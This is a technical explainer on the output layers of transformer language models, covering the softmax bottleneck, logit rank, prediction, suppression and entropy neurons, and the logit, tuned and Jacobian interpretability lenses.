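In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. The 160-million-parameter model, for example, fell from 40.3% to 38% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The singular values of the small models' unembeddings had become nearly equal, but at about the same time as the decline, a few large ones suddenly came to dominate. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show which change caused the other.

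In a second experiment, Godey and colleagues isolated the output layer by freezing several pretrained models and training new output matrices of limited rank on their final states. Perplexity worsened noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They concluded that the output layer is not a major bottleneck for wider models. GPT-2 Small (d = 768) is below this threshold, and Qwen3-8B (d = 4,096) is well above it.

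They also estimated how many dimensions the data need by counting which token follows each sequence of four tokens. An approximation of the resulting table of probabilities needed 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions before its error became negligible. This does not directly support the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues, because the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of *log*-probabilities, and a table of probabilities can have a far higher rank. For example, if the rows of the unembedding all lie at different angles on a circle, a long enough two-dimensional state pointing at any token's row makes that token nearly certain. A set of |V| texts, each with a different, nearly certain next token, then produces a probability table of rank |V| from logits of rank two.

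*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring how closely logits of limited rank can match observed next-token frequencies when no other part of a transformer restricts them. The rank was 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model in the study. The best match was far closer than any trained model came, even at the end of training, and the paper rejects the high-rank hypothesis on this basis. The models' remaining errors on that sample must therefore come mainly from somewhere other than the rank bound, though a larger or more varied set of texts might need a higher rank.

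### The likely tokens are easier to get right

Matching every token's probability exactly is a strict standard, since most tokens are very unlikely after any given text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision. On the circle, a state of length zero gives every token a probability of 1/|V|, and lengthening it towards one token raises that token's probability continuously towards one, so some length gives the required value. A final norm fixes the length, but a model with more dimensions can put the surplus length into a direction that has little effect on the token scores.

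Making more tokens likely at once needs more dimensions, as the opposite corners of the square show. If m tokens have linearly independent rows, which requires m ≤ d, then for any m values you choose, some state gives the tokens those logits. But that state also sets the logits of all the other tokens, and some of those may be too high.

In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to the m most likely tokens, for fairly large m. Their experiments on trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any output matrix can specify. The bottleneck remains for the many unlikely tokens, but errors there have less effect on which token the model chooses next.

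### Training through the same matrix

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm during training than it does to what a finished model can express. The loss at one position has a simple derivative with respect to the logits: each token's probability, minus one for the token that actually came next. Call this vector g. It has |V| entries, but the layers below receive only

$$W_U^\top g$$

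which has d. Any part of g at right angles to all the columns of $W_U$ disappears. On the square, with A and C each correct half the time and the state at (0, 0), the average of g is (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). It calls for higher scores for A and C and lower ones for B and D. Its dot product with both columns is zero, so the state receives no signal to change.

Across GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part had 95 to 99% of the length of g. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem rather than adding up to 100%. If the lost part has 95% of the length, the surviving part has $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}$, or 31%. At 99%, the surviving part has 14%. These values agree with the cosine similarities they measured between g and the surviving part, which were mostly 0.1 to 0.3.

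The compressed signal is still the exact derivative of the loss with respect to the state. It looks poor compared with changing every logit freely, which no model of width d can do. It matters more whether a wider output layer would train better, which Godey and Artzi tested with eight models of about two billion parameters. All had the same layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, but the rank of the output matrix ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached after about 11 billion. Even the step from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average score on downstream tests by 0.55 points.

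By contrast, the 2024 experiment with frozen layers found little loss for ranks above about 1,000. You would expect this difference if a wide output layer mainly helps the other layers learn. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different models and measures, and a low-rank output matrix also restricts what a model can express.

To separate the two effects, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express it. A transformer with d = 576 learned the language when the vocabulary had 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 symbols it failed at every learning rate they tried. The larger vocabulary also meant fewer examples of each symbol, about 300 instead of 40,000, so rarity may explain part of the failure.

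Mixing several softmax distributions doesn't remove this problem, because the gradient that returns to the d numbers has only d entries, whatever function turns them into logits. Godey and Artzi tried three changes to the training procedure, and all of them slowed learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) attributes both the limit on expression and the limit on training to the standard output layer.

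### Logits over longer continuations

The rank bound applies to one next token at a time. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied longer stretches of text. They built a matrix with one row for each opening text h and one column for each pair of a continuation f and a token v. Each entry is the logit of v after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

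For a single continuation, the output layer limits the rank to d. With n continuations side by side, the limit rises to nd, which is a weak constraint when n is large. Yet Golowich and colleagues found that the matrices were close to low-rank ones in a wide range of open models, with up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations. To keep the matrices manageable, they used 50 tokens per continuation, usually the most likely ones.

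*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that if the rank were exactly r, you could pick r openings and write the row of any other opening as a weighted sum of their rows. Golowich and colleagues tested whether these relations depend on the continuations by shuffling tokens among the continuations to produce nonsense. Many of the relations still held.

Training creates this low-rank structure. In OLMo-7B, the $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 0.536$. When $\alpha$ is above one half, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix grows. An untrained OLMo-1B had an $\alpha$ of only 0.374, and the low-rank structure appeared early in its training.

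The term "low rank" needs care here because the exponent, 0.536, is barely above the threshold. If that exponent held exactly in an infinitely large matrix, the largest 9,000 or so singular values would account for half the sum of squares, but reaching 90% would take tens of trillions. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. The average KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of the low-rank matrix is a more practical measure, and it fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500.

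### A model's width shows in its outputs

The logits lie in a subspace whose dimension depends on the model's width, d, so a model's outputs can reveal its width even when its developer keeps the weights secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to find that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reports that the same constraint exposes other non-public details of a model and can serve as a signature to detect when a provider has changed it.

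The final RMSNorm also restricts the logits by scaling every state to the same length. This puts all states on a sphere, which the gains and the unembedding then stretch into an ellipsoid within the subspace of possible logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes using the ellipsoid's shape to identify which model produced a set of outputs.

Carlini and colleagues could recover the full widths of ada and babbage from their outputs only because the models' final states varied, at least slightly, in every direction that the unembedding reads. The states therefore did not lie in a flat subspace of much lower dimension. The width only counts directions, so the states could still have varied far more along some directions than others.

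## What do the late layers write?

An MLP neuron writes along one fixed direction, whatever the text. You can multiply that direction by the unembedding to see which tokens' scores the neuron raises or lowers, without running the model. In the late layers, many neurons raise or lower the scores of a small set of related tokens. A few have almost no effect on any particular token but change how confident the model is.

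### A neuron's effect on every token

Take neuron u, which writes in direction $w_u$ with activation $n_u$. Leaving aside the gains of the final norm, its direct logit attribution for token v is

$$\frac{n_u\,(w_v\cdot w_u)}{s}$$

where $w_v$ is the token's unembedding row and s the norm's scale. The dot products for all tokens form the vector $W_Uw_u$, which depends only on the weights. The text determines $n_u$ and s, which stretch or shrink the whole vector. Suppose the MLP's write in the Paris–Rome example comes from one neuron with direction (2, 0, −1, 0) and an activation of 1. Its dot products are then 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and −1 for "the". Halving the activation would halve all three numbers.

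Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, checked whether these lists of tokens make sense to people. They took ten random neurons from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students matched 37% of GPT-2's tokens to a pattern, against 16% for random directions. In the other model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The lists therefore contain structure, though the students found no pattern for most of GPT-2's tokens. They probably missed some patterns, because they saw isolated tokens, many of them word fragments.

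A layer's whole MLP write is harder to interpret because it sums the outputs of thousands of neurons. When the students looked at whole writes in GPT-2, they matched only 12% of the tokens to a pattern, not counting common words and punctuation.

The lists also help predict what happens when you change a neuron. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting text.

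In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to all of a transformer's weights. For an attention head, they multiplied $W_OW_V$ by token vectors on both sides to get a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every other token. They left out LayerNorm because it changes the length of an update but not its direction. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking tokens only, but it hides any neuron that works by changing the length.

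All of these are direct effects, so a neuron's list of tokens is a less reliable guide to its role in an early layer than near the output.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons by the skew and kurtosis of their effects over the vocabulary. Both statistics are calculated by subtracting the mean from a neuron's |V| effects and dividing by the standard deviation. The skew is the average cube of the results, and the kurtosis is the average fourth power. Kurtosis is high when a few effects are far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether those effects are mostly positive or negative.

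Three made-up neurons with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens show how this works:

| Kind of neuron | Effect on the tokens | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 10 rise by 1, the rest stay at 0 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression | 10 fall by 1, the rest stay at 0 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | 500 rise by 1, 500 fall by 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two neurons can be recognized by their kurtosis, which is far above the bell curve's 3. A partition neuron has high variance instead, because it shifts the scores of most tokens in the vocabulary.

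In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a prediction neuron that raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest, which separates new words from continuations.

Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token is one they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it responds when a year is plausible but not certain. Many neurons raise or lower the same kind of token, and their errors may partly cancel, so together they could give a better estimate than any one of them. This fits McGrath and colleagues' observation that late MLPs in Chinchilla 7B normally lower the top token's logit.

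In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested this idea on words ending in "-ing". They trained linear probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, as you would expect if they are most active when their token is likely. Groups of neurons gave better predictions than any single neuron, so different neurons evidently carry different information. Some groups were more accurate than the model's own top guess. But a probe learns its own weights, so the model may not combine the neurons in the same way.

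These roles recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. In the later layers, nearly all of those were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such shared neurons through training and found them very stable, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing other neurons' outputs. However, the shared neurons in early layers seemed particularly important, so this effect isn't specific to the late layers.

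### Promotion first, suppression last

In five GPT-2 Medium models, Gurnee and colleagues found that prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network. Suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end. GPT-2's weight tying might have caused this pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five untied Pythia models and found largely the same result.

Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons in eleven GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the layers, or around layer 41 in a 48-layer model. It then fell, and suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons in the last few layers. The order was similar across the three families, but the Phi models had five to eight times the density of these neurons in GPT-2. In Phi, nearly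 15% of the neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons.

In each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 model, Geva and colleagues measured how the ten neurons with the largest writes affected whichever token was leading at that point. The average effect was zero or positive until the last two layers, where some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score. They concluded that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues later revised this conclusion, saying that late MLPs both promote and suppress tokens.

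Suppression can make a prediction more or less certain. In the Paris–Rome example, lowering the logit of "Rome" by 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.66 to 0.76, while lowering the logit of "Paris" by 1 reduces it to 0.41. So you can't tell from the number of suppression neurons whether the last layers make a prediction more certain. Lad and colleagues found that predictions became less certain in the final layers of some Pythia models.

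### Are late writes larger?

Lad and colleagues also found that the norm (length) of the MLP output grew with depth in all eleven models and peaked in the final layers. They take this as a sign that the last MLPs contribute more to the residual stream.

The state also grows with depth, so a longer write may turn it less. A write of length 10 can turn a state of length 50 by up to about 12 degrees, while a write of length 100 can turn a state of length 1,000 by at most about 6. To compare the influence of different layers, you would need to divide the length of each write by the length of the state it is added to, and the measured norms are not scaled this way.

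Reordering the layers gives more direct evidence. Swapping the last two layers damaged Pythia models about as much as disturbing the first layer, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions after the same swap. The last layer therefore has a special role in Pythia, but not in every model with large late writes.

A large write also doesn't necessarily change which tokens are likely. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron with the 15th-largest weight norm in the whole model, but its effects on token scores varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. This was surprising because no later layer could use its output, and because training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should have shrunk the neuron if it were useless.

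### The effective null space

Writing along some directions of the residual stream barely changes the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found these directions in GPT-2 Small by computing the singular value decomposition of the unembedding, $W_U=U\Sigma V^\top$. Its 768 singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, so the remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space.

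To see how much of a neuron's write falls into this space, let $V_0$ contain the last 12 columns of V and compute

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert V_0^\top w_u\rVert}{\lVert w_u\rVert}$$

A neuron that writes only into the effective null space has a ρ of 1, while a random direction has a ρ of about $\sqrt{12/768}\approx0.13$. Stolfo and colleagues examined six neurons that, like the one in GPT-2 Medium, have large weights but little effect on any particular token. All six wrote almost exclusively into the effective null space.

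GPT-2 Small's logits could vary along up to 768 dimensions, but the model leaves about a dozen of them nearly unused. Dropout may encourage this. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in whether training used dropout. The ten or so smallest singular values of the unembedding matrix were clearly lower in the version with dropout. The researchers compared only one pair of models, and they don't rule out that models trained without dropout also have neurons that write to these nearly unused dimensions.

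### How an entropy neuron lowers confidence

The neurons that write into the effective null space are called entropy neurons. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely.

In the Paris–Rome example, all three unembedding rows have a zero in the fourth coordinate, so the unembedding doesn't read it. The final state is (3, 2, 0, 0), with a scale of 1.80. Now let a neuron write 6 to the fourth coordinate, giving (3, 2, 0, 6). The dot products with the rows are still 5, 3 and 2, but the scale becomes

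$$s'=\sqrt{\tfrac{9+4+0+36}{4}}=3.5$$

Dividing by 3.5 instead of 1.80 shrinks every logit by the same factor:

| | Paris | Rome | the | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 2.77 | 1.66 | 1.11 | |
| Logits after | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.57 | |
| Probabilities before | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Probabilities after | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.03 |

The token ranking stays the same, but the probability distribution is flatter. Dividing the logits of the unchanged state by a temperature of 3.5/1.80 ≈ 1.94 before the softmax would give the same result. Direct logit attribution does not capture this effect because it holds the scale fixed.

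By reducing the model's confidence, the neuron raises the loss a little when the top guess is right and lowers it more when the model is badly wrong. The write raises the loss from 0.42 to 0.69 if the next token is "Paris", and lowers it from 2.08 to 1.54 if the next token is "the".

The effect depends on what the state already contains. If earlier writes put −6 in the fourth coordinate, adding 3 lowers the scale from 3.5 to 2.35, which makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Medium that writes in nearly the opposite direction to the entropy neuron (cosine similarity −0.89). Increasing its activation lowered the scale and the entropy. They also found that increasing the entropy neuron's own activation sometimes lowered the entropy. Cancellation of this kind could explain that result, but they left the question open.

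### Testing entropy neurons by ablation

If entropy neurons work through the norm, most of their effect should disappear when the norm's scale is fixed. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measuring how much the loss changed, first with a free scale and then with the scale fixed at its original value. For 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the two changes were about the same. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with a fixed scale, in some cases only a small fraction of the change with a free scale.

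About 80% of the neurons' effect passed through the norm in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma 2B. In those last two, most of the effect therefore reaches the output without a change in scale. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture or training explain the gap, but they did not test which ones matter.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small responds strongly to repeated text, where the model can copy what came earlier and is usually very confident. The researchers fed the model 100 tokens twice in a row and capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. This lowered the entropy by up to 70% during the second pass. With phrases that repeat naturally in web text, the drop was at most 20%. The neuron's activation fell when the researchers disabled the attention heads that detect repetition, so those heads help to activate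 it.

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism in another way, using their GPT-2 models with a constant in place of each LayerNorm scale. They found the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This raised the loss for all three neurons in the original model but had no effect in the model with constant scales.

This supports the proposed mechanism, although a write that the unembedding doesn't read can't affect the output of the last layer once the scale is constant. The size of the change is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning explains part of it. A control model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms also showed a much weaker effect. When Baroni and colleagues removed the norms, the average entropy of the model's predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. They consider this increase in confidence too large to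 be explained by the loss of the entropy neurons' effect alone.

Some neurons regulate confidence by changing the logits directly. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to resemble those frequencies. One neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model moves predictions closer to them. Surprisingly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Their explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

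### Other uses of weakly read directions

What earlier layers write to the unembedding's effective null space has little direct effect on the token scores. Later attention heads and MLPs can still use it, because they read the residual stream through their own matrices.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes dark signals in Llama 2 13B. These are the parts of a state that lie along the directions with the smallest singular values in the unembedding. They are essential for attention sinks, where a head puts much of its attention on the first token, so Cancedda also tried filters that removed the middle of the singular value spectrum but kept the dark signals.

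Attention sinks let a head output almost nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it can't give every position zero weight. But if the first token contributes very little, attending to it makes the head's output small. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output for the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They also found MLP neurons that increase a later head's attention to the first token, which reduces that head's output.

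These directions barely affect the logits, so removing them just before the unembedding would leave the token scores almost unchanged. But removing them in an earlier layer could damage the model by disrupting the attention heads that follow.

### Attention heads that suppress copied tokens

Attention heads can suppress tokens too, as the copy-suppression heads in the name task of Gupta and colleagues do.

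The mechanism has two parts. First, when the current state already favours a token, its query has to match the keys at positions where that token appeared before. Second, the head's write, $W_OW_V\bar{x}_j$, has to point away from that token's unembedding row. In the table that Dar and colleagues compute for a head, the second part would appear as negative numbers on the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself.

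Suppose the text in the Paris–Rome example mentions Rome earlier, and a head attends to that mention and writes (−1, 0, −1, 0), the negative of the unembedding row for "Rome". The final state becomes (2, 2, −1, 0), with a scale of 1.5. The probability of "Rome" falls from 0.22 to 0.11, and that of "Paris" rises from 0.66 to 0.79. Unlike a suppression neuron, which always lowers the same tokens, this head can lower a different token in each text.

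### What changes in newer models

The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2024. The two later studies, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* and one by Baroni and colleagues, are from 2025 but also used GPT-2. In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues used the vocabulary effects of output weights to choose components in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but they did not count the prediction or suppression neurons in each layer.

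The evidence that newer designs work this way is better for entropy neurons, because the tests included Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B, which use RMSNorm and gated MLPs, as many recent models do. The mechanism requires only a norm that divides by the length of the hidden state and some directions that the unembedding maps close to zero.

Prediction and suppression neurons are harder to identify in models with gated MLPs. The models in which Lad and colleagues counted these neurons all have ungated MLPs, where activations can be large and positive but never fall below about −0.17, so each neuron pushes its tokens' scores almost entirely in one direction. In a gated MLP, the activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, so a single neuron could raise the scores of year tokens in one text and lower them in another. To classify it, you would need to measure its activations on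 real text as well as the skew of its weights.

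## What do earlier layers show when read as tokens?

The unembedding can turn any vector of length d into token scores, including a state from the middle of the model. Researchers use this to track how a prediction changes from layer to layer. But training fits the unembedding only to final states, and an earlier layer may hold the same information along different directions. The logit lens makes no correction for this, while the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each use an extra matrix to correct for it.

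### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the final norm and the unembedding directly to the state $x^l$ after layer l:

$$\text{logit lens}(x^l)=W_U\,\text{norm}(x^l)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced it. Since the final state is $x^l$ plus everything that later layers write, the lens gives the scores the model would produce if all those later writes were zero. In the Paris–Rome example, softmax turns the readouts into these probabilities:

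| State | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| After attention: (1, 2, 1, 0) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| After the MLP: (3, 2, 0, 0) | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

"Rome" scores highest early on only because the embedding of "is" happens to equal the unembedding row for "Rome". At that point the model hasn't used the word "France" at all. A token can therefore rank first in the readout without any computation that supports it.

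In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the readouts usually moved gradually towards the final prediction. Early readouts were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of the right kind. After "model with 175", for example, the readout was "million" at some layers before the model's final prediction, a comma. The text actually continued with "billion". The token the model finally predicted often ranked high by the middle layers.

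One exception was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached a high rank only in the last few layers, even though the model must already have stored the information needed to copy it. From the start, nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what a state contains.

Later researchers used readouts of this kind for many purposes. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) summarises several of their results, including the finding that multilingual models pass through English-like states before they produce another language.

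### Why it works better near the output

Reading earlier layers as tokens isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate the coordinates at every layer, which would make its intermediate readouts meaningless. Trained transformers tend not to do this because each layer adds to the existing state, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Weight decay probably helps too, since it favours many small changes over one large one.

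You can see the role of the residual connections by asking how a small change to the state at layer l affects the final state at the same position. If $F'_k$ is the derivative of everything layer k writes, the answer is

$$\frac{\partial x^L}{\partial x^l}=(I+F'_L)(I+F'_{L-1})\cdots(I+F'_{l+1})$$

Every factor contains the identity matrix I because of the residual connection, and the logit lens treats the whole product as I. With one layer left, the only error is $F'_L$, but errors compound over more layers. If each layer alters a small change in the hidden state by at most 5% of its length, the product differs from I by at most about 10% after two layers and about 600% after forty. The actual difference may be smaller because the errors of different layers can partly cancel.

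### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, documented several failures of the logit lens on models released in 2021 and 2022. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. An earlier fix by nostalgebraist, running the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it, only partly solved the problem in GPT-Neo.

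The readouts were also biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters. If a lens favours certain tokens in every text, a change in their probability from one layer to the next is weak evidence of how the model processed a particular text.

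Belrose and colleagues give two explanations. The later layers' writes may have an average far from zero, so leaving them out produces a kind of vector that the unembedding never received in training. The states also drift: the directions along which they vary change with depth. To measure this, the researchers compared the covariance matrices A and B of two layers using

$$\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

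which treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine similarity. In Pythia 12B, two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

This measure could miss some drift. If two features with equal variance swapped directions, the matrix would stay the same even though the meaning of both directions had changed.

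### The tuned lens

To correct for both problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(x^l)=W_U\,\text{norm}(A_lx^l+b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents the average of what the later layers would add, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the layer's directions to those of the final state. Training starts with $A_l=I$ and $b_l=0$, which makes the formula identical to the logit lens. It keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, over about 65 million tokens.

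In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens. A lens trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, but less well the more the two layers' covariance matrices differed (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports the view that drift causes part of the logit lens's poor performance. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, with little loss in performance.

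Like a linear probe, the tuned lens could pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed them from the model's own states. Removing these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. They also checked whether an intervention changed the two outputs in similar ways, for example by raising the probability of the same word. They concluded that the lens and the model rely on similar features.

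However, a lens that predicts the output better doesn't necessarily describe the state better. Suppose that in the Paris–Rome example the MLP writes (2, 0, −1, 0) after every text. A tuned lens for the state after attention would learn this vector as its $b_l$ and give "Paris" a probability of 0.66, although the MLP hasn't run yet and "Paris" and "the" still tie for the highest score in the state itself.

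### The Jacobian lens

A team at Anthropic proposed a lens that needs no training on the model's predictions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to an intermediate state would change the final state. The derivative of one vector with respect to another is a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row a and column b says how much coordinate a of the final state changes per unit of change in coordinate b of the intermediate state. They average this matrix over many texts and positions:

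$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_j}{\partial x^l_i}\right]_{j\ge i},\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(x^l)=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_lx^l)$$

Here i is the position of the intermediate state and j is the same position or a later one. Including later positions matters because much of what a model computes isn't used to predict the next token. In a text that begins "Michael Jordan", the model may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", even though that word is unlikely to come next.

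Averaging across texts removes effects that are specific to one text. A direction that raises a word's score across many unrelated texts is more plausibly the model's general way of representing that word than one that raises it in a single text. The standard corpus was 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, but even a lens made from 10 passages beat the other two lenses on the paper's main tests.

The logit lens is the special case $J_l=I$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two lenses coincide at the last layer, because no later layer changes the state. In practice, the standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 measures the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

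The Jacobian also differs from the tuned lens's trained matrix in the example with the constant MLP write. A constant has a derivative of zero, so $J_l=I$, and the Jacobian lens leaves out what the MLP will add, giving "Paris" and "the" 0.41 each. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a more general version of this argument in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. He argues that a trained map learns what usually accompanies a concept by the end of the model, including the results of later processing. The derivative stays closer to what the state contains now because it measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off much of that processing.

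### Which lens shows intermediate steps?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same depths as the Jacobian lens, but only word fragments in the first 58% of the layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers.

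Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call this skipping ahead. The tuned lens seems to use early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every later layer. "Mars" did appear lower in the lens's list at some layers.

They then assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and they measured how high each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions with several factual steps and for word associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typos. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing in two sets.

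The order reverses when the lenses are tested on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every layer, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Each lens does best on the measure closest to its purpose, so a single score isn't enough to call one of them the best.

The comparison also shows how well the logit lens's assumption holds at different depths. Each lens assigns every token a direction in the residual stream (for the Jacobian lens, a row of $W_UJ_l$). In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the two lenses' directions for the same token were nearly at right angles. Their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the way through the model and approached 1 in the last few layers.

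In the first third of the layers, none of the lenses gave meaningful readouts, and the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Almost all of the difference between its readouts and the logit lens's came from the vector $b_l$, which is the same for every text. Its better predictions at those depths therefore reflect what is common in text generally rather than information from the hidden state.

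The same contrast appears in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is then the top token through layer 24. This is a single prompt, chosen as an illustration.

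### Replications and criticisms

Nanda's team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda accepts that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, but expects it to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. He sees it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

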